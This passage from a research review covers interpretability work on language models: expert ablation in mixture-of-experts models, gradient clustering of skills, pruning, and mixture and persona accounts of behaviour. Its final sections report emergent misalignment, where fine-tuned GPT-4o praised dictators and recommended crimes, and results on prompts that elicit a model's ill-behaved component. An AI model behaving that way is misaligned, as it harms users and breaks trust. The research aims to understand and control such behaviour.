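|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off, on average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
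| Right answers that became wrong | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| The same, with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same, with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Questions lost in every language | 69 (18%) | 38 (12%) |

Switching off about 0.3% of the experts therefore cost GLM nearly half of its right answers to these questions. But it removed few facts completely. For 312 of the 381 questions, GLM could still give the right answer in at least one language. (The criterion is strict, because a single right answer is enough to keep a question off the list of losses, even in a language where the model had previously been wrong.)

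### How specific the damage is

Switching off another question's experts is the more informative control, because it would also have reduced accuracy if the method had merely found experts for giving short factual answers. It did only two or three percentage points more damage than switching off random experts. The prehistory questions are an especially good test, assuming that the researchers exchanged experts within each dataset, as their separate figures suggest. Those questions all belong to one subject, yet switching off another question's experts made only 8.0% of GLM's right answers wrong, compared with 47.5% for the question's own experts. Most of the selected experts were selected for only one question.

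Neither control matches the selected experts for how much the model uses them on the question being asked. The selection method picked only experts that had a noticeable weight when the model answered that question correctly, whereas a random expert runs for only about one token in sixteen. A stricter control would switch off experts that are as active on the question as the selected ones, but equally active whether the answer is right or wrong.

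Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, used a matched control of this sort in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but for a broad concept and only one expert at a time. In one layer, they removed an expert that the router often picks for religious words and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert that it does not often pick for them. Over 64 prompts, the probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more for the first expert, but the confidence interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the difference is not reliable. Removing one expert in one layer is a much smaller intervention than removing 17 across the model, so this result does not contradict the one for facts, but it leaves open how much of the 35.5% would remain with a matched control.

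The routing weights are also averaged over tokens that include the answer. When the model is right, it writes "Homo habilis", and some experts may receive higher weights simply because they process those words. The ablation shows that the selected experts as a group affect the answer, but some of them might help to write out a name after the model has recalled it. Bandarkar and colleagues say that their method does not establish whether an expert stores a fact or supports some other step in retrieving it.

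They also tried the method with 11 English versions of each question instead of translations into 31 languages. The English rewordings produced fewer mixed results, and the experts found this way mattered less. Switching them off turned 34.5% of GLM's right answers wrong, compared with 50.1% for translations of questions from the same dataset. In Qwen3 the figures were 18.2% and 34.5%, although rewordings and translations yielded almost the same number of experts per question. Which experts count as a fact's own therefore depends partly on which variations of the question we compare.

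### Facts that survive

The experiment compares a model's right and wrong answers to the same question across languages, so it excludes facts that the model knows in every language, such as the capital of France. Among the questions it does cover, ablation worked much less well when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that such facts have more robust support in the model, but call this speculative. The small number of wrong answers to these questions could also contribute, by weakening the rank test. Either way, we cannot apply the 48% figure to well-known facts.

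When the researchers raised the limit on experts per question from 25 to as many as 65 in GLM, the share of right answers lost on the 31-language questions levelled off. The extra experts that passed the tests seem to have mattered little, but few questions had that many candidates, so the result does not rule out that a larger set of experts could remove a fact.

Around 4% of wrong answers became right after ablation, while just repeating a question changes about 2% of answers. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that the model sometimes reaches the fact by a different route when its usual one is blocked. If so, the same must have happened for some answers that stayed right, much like self-repair in dense models, and the 48% would understate how many answers depend on the selected experts.

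The gains are weak evidence that particular facts have backups, because random ablation produced just as many (3.9% in GLM, the same as ablating a question's own experts). Any small disturbance seems able to tip an uncertain answer either way. Rerouting is still possible, since another expert immediately replaces each one that is switched off, and the changed hidden state may lead routers in later layers to select different experts too. To show that another route has taken over, researchers would have to identify the replacement experts and switch those off as well.

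Removing experts without replacing them can also have little effect on a model's predictions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) set the outputs of up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE to zero, starting with the expert with the highest weight. In the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the network, removing seven raised the average loss on Wikipedia text by less than 0.083. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next word, so this probability typically fell by at most about 8%. In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431, a fall in probability of about 35%. These are averages over ordinary text, in which most words don't require a rare fact, so the loss may barely change even if a few answers depend on the removed experts.

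The damage can add up if every layer loses experts. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen1.5-MoE with its shared expert and only some of the four routed experts it normally uses per token in each layer. With only the top-ranked routed expert, the right answer to simple factual and linguistic prompts was among the model's ten most likely tokens in 82% of cases, close to the usual 85%. With only the second-ranked one, this fell to 4%. The model can therefore work without most of its routed experts in every layer, as long as it keeps the top-ranked one.

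Engmann and colleagues also tested four general statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert or how large the expert's output is, in five layers of each of three models. These statistics did not predict which active expert matters more for a given token. This gives some support to comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as the cross-lingual method does, rather than looking for the most active experts.

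Removing a single expert sometimes has a large effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report that removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is one of their strongest cases, but it doesn't test whether the model knows a fact, because many words could correctly follow that prompt. A model that no longer favours "brain" may know just as much about medicine.

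### Switching experts on

If the selected experts contained the whole fact, making the router use them should help the model in languages where it fails. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried this by raising the experts' router scores in all languages, but the answers did not improve. They suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when the model fails. The model therefore needs these experts for some answers, but this test suggests that they are not enough on their own.

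Athmaram and colleagues found a similar limit for concepts. They identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses most for Chinese religious words, then forced the model to use them while it continued neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words was seven times as high as with random experts, but still only 0.8%, and the model's text hardly changed. Forcing an expert to run can push the model towards a subject, but it doesn't supply a particular fact about that subject.

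An experiment by Li and colleagues seems at first to show the opposite. Suppressing one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered its score on factual prompts by 29%, and forcing a single expert in the next layer to run brought the score to 85% of its original level. If both figures have the same baseline, the score rose from 71% to 85%, so the expert made up for about half of the loss. But the model could already answer the questions, and the researchers had damaged only one head, so most of the information the expert needed was probably still there. The expert was also among the most important for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so it was not specific to one fact.

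In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such a widely used expert can carry information about a particular fact. They applied causal tracing to the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and measured the score of the right answer minus that of a false one, such as "Milan". Restoring the whole output of layer 44 at the last token raised this difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring only expert 69's contribution in that layer raised it by 0.46, while the other active experts averaged about 0.06 each.

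The router had picked expert 69 for at least half of the facts used to select it, so it is not specific to any one of them. But it evidently adds different information for different facts. When Lu and colleagues inserted the contribution it had made for a different fact, the difference fell slightly, by 0.03. The cross-lingual method could not have found expert 69, because it does not search layer 44. Even in the layers it does search, the method would drop an expert that is heavily used for many questions.

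Restoring expert 69 never made the right answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out in the chosen layer, but the pair the router had picked did better than other pairs. Lu and colleagues kept the router's choices fixed, so their results show what an expert contributes when it runs, but not how the model would behave without it.

### Do some kinds of fact depend on fewer experts?

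Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of fact. For each relation, such as a country and its capital, they found the 100 neurons that most increased the probability of the right answer, then blocked the ten routed experts that contained the most of these neurons. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

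| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| A country's language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| A person's birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| The colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| The category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |

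Li and colleagues conclude that geographical questions depend on a few specialised experts, while questions about objects draw on many. The result for capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE fits this, but little else does. The same model's score barely fell on countries' languages, which are also geographical, and OLMoE lost a larger share of its score on fruit colours than on capitals. (The paper's abstract mentions a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the score for capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%.) The study also reports no control in which random experts were switched off, so some of the losses may be unrelated to the kind of fact.

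The paper attributes the greater resilience of Qwen1.5-MoE to its depth and its shared expert. The shared expert is a plausible reason, since it contained about three quarters of the 100 neurons identified as most important and stayed on when the researchers blocked ten routed experts. The test also covers whole relations rather than single facts. Blocking the experts for capitals could damage the model's ability to name any capital without removing the information that distinguishes Canada's from Australia's.

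### Are MoE models more robust than dense ones?

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Deconstructing Pre-training*, 2026) compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense model OLMo-7B on prompts from the same collection of relations. They ranked attention heads and feed-forward neurons by how much each directly raises the probability of the right answer, switched off the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much less often the right answer appeared among the ten most likely tokens.

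| Switched off | Loss in OLMoE (MoE) | Loss in OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| The top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| The top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| The top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

They interpret this as evidence that MoE models spread their knowledge more widely. But the results for attention heads don't test whether knowledge is stored in experts, because attention works the same way in both models, without a router or experts. The ten heads may matter less in OLMoE because other heads can move the same information, or because its experts need less help from attention. We couldn't infer from either explanation how many experts hold a fact.

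The test on neurons is closer to the question, because OLMoE's feed-forward neurons are all inside experts. But the top 1% of neurons may be scattered over many experts, and switching them off does not make the router replace any expert. A model could be little affected by this and still lose a fact when 20 whole experts are switched off, or the reverse.

The two models also differ in more than their experts. OLMoE has 256 heads (16 in each of 16 layers) and OLMo has 1,024 (32 in each of 32 layers), so masking ten heads removes 3.9% of OLMoE's but only 1% of OLMo's. This makes OLMoE's small loss more surprising. But OLMoE trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics, and its losses from masking heads shrank as training went on. The averages in the table appear to cover versions saved throughout training, so differences in the length and content of training could explain part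 of the contrast.

It is also doubtful that small losses mean knowledge is widely spread. Wang, Li and colleagues report that increases in importance during training were more concentrated in OLMoE, where the top 1% of neurons received on average 49% of the increase, compared with 26% in OLMo. A small loss could also mean that the ranking missed heads and neurons that affect the answer indirectly, through later layers. The study gives no results for random heads or neurons, which would help to judge this.

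Li and colleagues call OLMoE fragile, but they compared it with Qwen1.5-MoE, not a dense model, so their result does not contradict the finding that OLMoE is robust. To find out whether experts make facts harder to remove, researchers would need an MoE model and a dense model trained on the same text. They could then select components for the same individual facts in both models, remove equal shares of the parameters active for each token, and check how many facts each model still recalls.

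## Grouping behaviours into skills by their gradients

Researchers can start from a model's predictions rather than its neurons or experts, grouping predictions that seem to rely on the same skill and then asking whether each skill has its own place in the network. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this approach a theory and a method in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They conjecture that a model's ability consists of many discrete skills, called quanta, each an indivisible module that does a basic job such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. If they are right, a complete list of quanta would amount to a list of the model's parts.

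### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, following a power law in the number of parameters, while particular abilities often appear suddenly at a certain size. Their theory makes three assumptions: a model either has a quantum or lacks it, it learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

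Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let quantum k matter for a share pₖ of all predictions, with pₖ proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Suppose that each prediction depends on only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has the average loss

L = a + (b − a) · Σ pₖ, summed over all k > n

The sum is the share of predictions the model has not yet mastered, and it shrinks roughly as n^(−α). If α is 1, the second quantum comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. Doubling the number of learned quanta then roughly halves the loss above a.

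If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, so this remaining loss falls as N^(−α). The model learns each quantum in a jump, but one jump changes the average so little that the curve looks smooth. Similarly, if learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, rare quanta need a larger training set, and the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)) for D examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on both results in a formula for models limited in both parameters and data.

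The derivation specifies how many parameters a quantum takes up but not which ones, so it would still hold if every quantum were spread thinly over the entire network.

### Do models learn in steps?

Michaud and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks for the parity of three particular bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and an extra bit indicates which subtask applies. The subtask frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks one after another, roughly from common to rare, while their average loss fell smoothly.

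Loss fell faster during training than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training.

For real language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law with α = 0.083, but the largest did not fit the curve. On a few tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts when a prediction needs a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The researchers use terms from genetics for these two kinds of prediction, calling the first monogenic and the second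 polygenic, meaning that many quanta contribute to it.

Polygenic predictions make the theory hard to refute, because any gradual improvement can be explained as the sum of many small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that assuming learning is gradual might be simpler. They also say that some of the sudden drops could be noise, and that larger models might learn different things instead of adding quanta to a fixed list.

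A smooth average loss curve is not evidence for quanta either, because other theories also predict it. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes one part of the loss to interference between features in superposition and another to the way layers average out errors. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the power law from statistics of language, such as how vocabulary grows with text length.

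The assumption that models learn skills in order of frequency also fails when one skill builds on another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks to compute the parity of 16 bits. When the training data also included four simpler tasks, each covering four of the bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit task. None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone learned it within two billion examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models also learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

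### Clustering predictions

To look for quanta in a trained model, Michaud and colleagues use gradients. The gradient for a predicted token is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that token would change if the parameter increased. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, the researchers reason, the two gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions. They measure this with cosine similarity:

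cosine = g · h / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

Imagine a model with only four parameters and these gradients:

| Prediction | Gradient |
|---|---|
| "5" after "2, 3, 4," | (4, 2, 0, 0) |
| "9" after "6, 7, 8," | (6, 2, 0, 0) |
| A comma after "A few moments later" | (0, 0, 4, 2) |

The first two gradients have a dot product of 4 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 28 and lengths of 4.47 and 6.32, so their cosine is 28/28.3 = 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. The third gradient has a cosine of 0 with each of the others, an angle of 90 degrees. The method then converts each angle to a similarity between 0 and 1, which gives 0.95 for the first pair and 0.5 for the other two pairs. Spectral clustering uses these similarities as the strengths of links between predictions, and groups the predictions so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. It would put the two number sequences in one group and the comma in another.

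Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model, sorting 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. They used only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%, because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. They also left out many tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier passage.

Many clusters, though not all, had a recognisable theme. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually made for the same reason. A more abstract cluster contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, whatever that number was. The researchers also clustered predictions of a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", another of the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and a third of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

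Michaud and colleagues call the method neither very principled nor scalable. It puts each token in only one cluster, as if every prediction depended on a single skill, although their own results suggest that most depend on several. They also had no way to know the right number of clusters. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups found this way often do not correspond to skills a person could interpret.

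If the theory is right, the sizes of the clusters should also follow a power law. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the loss curves imply a slope of −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24 and considered this close enough, because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But when they tested the method on a parity network whose slope they had set to −1.4, they measured about −1.1. Because of this error of 0.3, the agreement for Pythia is only weak support for the theory.

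*Gradient Atoms* (2026), a newer method that also groups gradients, mostly found types of task. It breaks training gradients down into 500 recurring patterns and scores each for coherence, which is high if the documents that share the pattern have very similar gradients. Only five patterns scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. The five were short factual answers, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The patterns reflected how the model responds rather than subjects such as science or history. A general pattern for short factual answers could not separate knowledge of France's capital from knowledge of Canada's.

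### The same clusters in a fully mixed network

It is tempting to conclude from a clean cluster that the model has a separate part for the skill. Cosine similarity cannot support this conclusion, for a reason that is an inference from the formula and not a finding of the studies discussed here. The cosine depends only on the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them, and rotating the space of parameters changes neither. For any rotation R and any two gradients g and h,

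(Rg) · (Rh) = g · h

We can rotate the three earlier gradients by mapping each (w, x, y, z) to ½(w+x+y+z, w−x+y−z, w+x−y−z, w−x−y+z).

| Prediction | Network A | Network B (rotated) |
|---|---|---|
| "5" after "2, 3, 4," | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 3, 1) |
| "9" after "6, 7, 8," | (6, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 4, 2) |
| A comma after "A few moments later" | (0, 0, 4, 2) | (3, 1, −3, −1) |

In network A, the number sequences depend only on the first two parameters and the comma only on the last two. In network B, every prediction depends on all four. But the cosines are still 0.99, 0 and 0, so the algorithm receives the same input for both networks and returns the same clusters. Clean clusters are therefore compatible with skills in separate components and with skills that are completely mixed. (Rotating the parameters of a real network would usually ruin it. The example only compares two possible sets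 of gradients.)

The problem is worse in large networks, where gradients can be almost orthogonal even when no parameters specialise. Two random directions in a space of 19 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, even though each involves every parameter.

A small change to the parameters that affects one prediction in a cluster will tend to affect the others. This links the skill to a direction in parameter space, much as a feature is a direction in the space of hidden states. To link the skill to neurons, researchers would have to check whether the cluster's gradients are concentrated in a few neurons, or remove neurons and see which skills get worse.

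### Skills that the plain loss hides

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that allows one prediction to depend on several skills. They follow the loss on each token throughout training and assume that tokens whose loss drops at the same time rely on the same newly learned skill. Because a token may benefit from several such breakthroughs, they first split each change in its loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space. They call the method POLCA. For a direction b,

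contribution ≈ (b · gradient for the token) × (b · change in the parameters)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose a token's gradient is −4 along one direction and 3 along another, and a training step moves the parameters by 0.1 along both. The contributions are −0.4 and +0.3. The plain loss falls by only 0.1, which hides the larger improvement along the first direction. By clustering the tokens separately for each direction, the method can put one token in several clusters.

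Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering by plain loss separated the digits of the answer by position but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one, so they compared several ways of splitting the loss. The second column of the table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster. The third gives the share of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the plain loss had flattened out.

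| Clustering based on | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Directions in which the loss curves most (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA had an advantage in this comparison because it clusters the tokens again for each of up to 50 directions, which gives it more chances to produce one very pure cluster. Still, its best cluster contained 74% of the carries (excluding tokens the algorithm set aside as outliers), so it was not just a small, lucky selection.

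Random directions isolated carrying better than single parameters did, even though each direction mixes all the network's parameters. This fits the rotation argument. Some parameters could still be dedicated to carrying, since the comparison used only 50 of the 9 million. The choice of directions matters much more for finding late breakthroughs, which random directions rarely revealed.

The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers generated the descriptions from parts of speech, so they were unlikely to recognise a cluster of related facts. They note that a single direction could still represent many concepts in superposition.

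Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that splitting the loss by direction can locate a breakthrough in the weights. But a direction can involve every parameter, and a shared drop in loss is only a correlation. An experimenter could test the link by undoing the weights' movement along one direction and checking whether the model loses the ability to carry digits in addition while keeping its other skills.

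### Modes in training data

Gradient clusters can be useful even if they reveal nothing about components. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, used them to sort training data by style of reasoning, or mode. They wanted to fix a model's tendency to try the same approach each time it attempts a problem, which it often does. Suppose one approach solves a problem half the time and another never does. If the model picks one at random and uses it for all ten attempts, its chance of success is ½ × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 50%. If it makes five attempts with each approach, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

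Wu and colleagues control which mode the model uses by either training a separate model on each mode or putting a mode label in front of each training example. If the modes are unlabelled, they compute a gradient for each worked solution, compress the gradients and cluster them. They tested this on solutions that two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote to mathematical problems. The clusters matched the solutions' true sources with an F1 of 98.7%, and training with them worked almost as well as training with the correct labels.

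They then used NuminaMath, a mathematical dataset with unknown modes. Training with the clusters improved the chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts by up to 10% over standard training. Some of this gain may come from dividing the data into groups of any kind. In an earlier experiment with number puzzles, random groups sometimes helped too, though not more than groups based on the search strategy.

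The compression step, a random projection, replaces the gradient with a shorter list in which every entry mixes all the parameters. It roughly preserves angles, which is all that clustering by angle needs. The method therefore recovered the source of a solution without keeping track of which parameter was which. Its modes are groups of training examples, and the experiment did not test whether a model trained on all of them would handle them in different places. (Other researchers assign a place in advance by training separate expert models on clusters of text.)

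### Pruning a network down to one skill

A direct way to test whether a skill has its own neurons is to remove the other neurons and see what the network can still do. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark did this in small networks whose skills they had defined. The input had 18 bits in six groups of three. The networks learned the parity of each group, the parity of the first three groups together and the parity of the last three together. The two larger skills share no input bits, so the task allows a network to handle them in separate neurons.

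The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first large skill, and pruned the neurons with the smallest effect first. They then trained the pruned network on that skill for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so any recovery must come from mechanisms that survived the pruning.

Even when they pruned as much as possible while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first skill, a little training could often bring back part of the second. Some neurons mattered for most of the skills in both halves of the task. But the outcome varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and in some the same procedure removed the second skill permanently. Whether two skills share neurons therefore depends partly on chance, and a result from one trained network may not hold for another.

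In the 2023 experiment with 500 parity subtasks, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, although the clusters did not reflect how often each subtask occurred. The pruning experiment used different networks, but it shows that skills of this kind can be distinct and still share neurons, as the rotation argument allows.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark could separate the skills by training the networks further with a penalty called group lasso:

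penalty = λ Σ √(sum of a neuron's squared weights), summed over all neurons

The penalty favours networks in which some neurons have all their weights at zero. Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If the weights are (3, 4) and (0, 0), the sum is 5 + 0 = 5. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, although the individual weights are the same size. Training therefore tends to concentrate the weights the network needs in a few neurons and push the rest to zero.

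After 10,000 steps with this penalty on the first large skill alone, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing that skill, but they could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning. The procedure separates the skills by erasing the second, so it shows that the first fits into a small set of neurons but not that it was confined to them before the procedure.

### Keeping only Python

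The same researchers also tried to reduce a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to one broad skill, predicting Python code, by removing feed-forward neurons and whole dimensions of the hidden state. Testing each of these would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's importance from the gradient. Pruning quickly raised the loss on Python, but further training on Python code brought it down again. For a given size, this took less data than training a model from scratch, even one that learned from a larger model's outputs, so the pruned models must have kept something useful.

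Which parts the researchers removed hardly mattered, as long as they trained the model afterwards. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the hidden state's dimensions, choosing them either by importance or at random. The randomly pruned model did worse at first. But after 5,365 training steps, its loss was 1.301, and the model pruned by importance had returned to the original loss of about 1.3. The researchers see no sign that the features for Python are in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that their importance scores can identify.

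Part of the difficulty is the scores, which estimate the effect of removing a component. The researchers measured the actual effect for a sample of components and compared it with the estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the hidden state, so the dimensions scored as important were close to a random choice. The researchers also say that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so they could not tell whether either kind of pruning had removed other abilities.

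Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues. They found that removing the neurons most important for code harmed programming far more than removing random ones, but they tested the model immediately afterwards. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed the least important neurons and retrained their model for thousands of steps. Both results could hold for the same model if it relies on certain neurons for code but can learn to use others instead. In that case, removing a skill's neurons would disable the skill only until someone retrained the model.

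## The model as a mixture of latent concepts and characters

One can start with the texts a model learned from instead of looking for skills in its parameters. Each text has a source, such as an encyclopaedia, a forum user or a villain in a novel, which the text often doesn't name. To predict text well, a model must in effect infer the kind of source from the words so far. On this account, the model behaves like a mixture of many sources, and a prompt changes the weight of each.

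### Inferring the source

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although none of its parameters change. For a list of possible sources z, which they call latent concepts, the formula is

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(next | prompt, z) · p(z | prompt), summed over all z

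The second factor is a source's weight given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the source's prior (its weight before the prompt) times the probability that the source would produce the prompt.

Suppose there are two sources. Source A has a prior of 0.1 and source B has 0.9, but A gives every token of the prompt twice the probability that B does. After four tokens, the evidence favours A by 2⁴ = 16 to 1, so its weight is

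0.1 × 16 / (0.1 × 16 + 0.9) = 1.6/2.5 = 0.64

| Tokens read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of source A | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

If A gives the next word "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from 0.18 to 0.61 over these four tokens, although neither source has changed.

Xie and colleagues give the example prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Short biographies usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so the examples give more weight to the biography concept, which leads to "Polish". But the prompt jumps to another person after each nationality, which is improbable in ordinary text and could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the prediction is still the best possible one if each example's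 evidence for the right concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps. For instance, if an example favours the right concept by 16 to 1 and a jump can weaken that by at most a factor of 8, each example still at least doubles the odds. If a jump could weaken it by a factor of 20, the guarantee would no longer apply.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training texts perfectly, so it applies to any system that has done so, whatever its internal structure. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in the prompt. Larger models did this better than smaller ones even at the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

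Researchers also disagree about whether real language models follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that tested the martingale property, a consequence of the rule. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian model that adds its own predictions to the prompt as further examples should keep making the same predictions on average. The study found that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The mixture formula may still be a useful approximation.

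### Many mixtures for one model

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model's behaviour as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. They prove, under certain assumptions, that some prompt can make the model behave like the ill-behaved part, however small that part's initial weight.

The main objection to all such accounts is that the same distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. Imagine a model whose replies are helpful 60% of the time, sarcastic 30% and harmful 10%. One description gives it two characters:

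- a decent one with a weight of 0.9, whose replies are helpful two thirds of the time and otherwise sarcastic
- a villain with a weight of 0.1, whose replies are always harmful

Another description also has two characters, with a weight of 0.5 each:

- a saint, whose replies are always helpful
- a cynic, whose replies are helpful 20% of the time, sarcastic 60% and harmful 20%

Both descriptions add up to exactly 60%, 30% and 10%, but a villain makes up a small part of the model in the first, while the second has no villain and a cynic makes up half of the model.

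A longer conversation can distinguish the two descriptions only if each character chooses every reply independently. In that case, after one harmful reply, the first description predicts that the next will certainly be harmful, and the second predicts a 20% chance. If a character's replies can depend on its earlier ones, we can split the probabilities of whole conversations in any number of ways, and every split gives the same prediction for the next reply, because the prediction depends only on the total. Watching a prompt shift the model's behaviour therefore can't show which mixture is right unless we restrict what form a component can take. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that any two-part split gives one part that behaves at least as well as the whole and one that behaves no better, and they restrict their results to parts that differ enough.

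A mixture account would tell us more about the model itself if researchers could find one of the mixture's modes inside the model, strengthen or weaken it, and see the behaviour change as the account predicts.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

Emergent misalignment offers a good test. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Misaligned answers made up 20% of its replies to eight selected questions and 6% of its replies to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

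*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this in terms of characters, or personas. In this account, which the paper doesn't claim to have originated, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training texts, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so training on such code gives malicious characters more weight. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it is only evidence of following instructions. The same reasoning covers results unrelated to malice. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

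Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the characters explain. They also warn that the representations a model keeps from its original training may be easier to interpret than those it develops later. If so, researchers would mostly find evidence for this account because the representations that support it are easier to interpret.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set made it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, they selected the ten that most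 affected misalignment when added to the hidden states.

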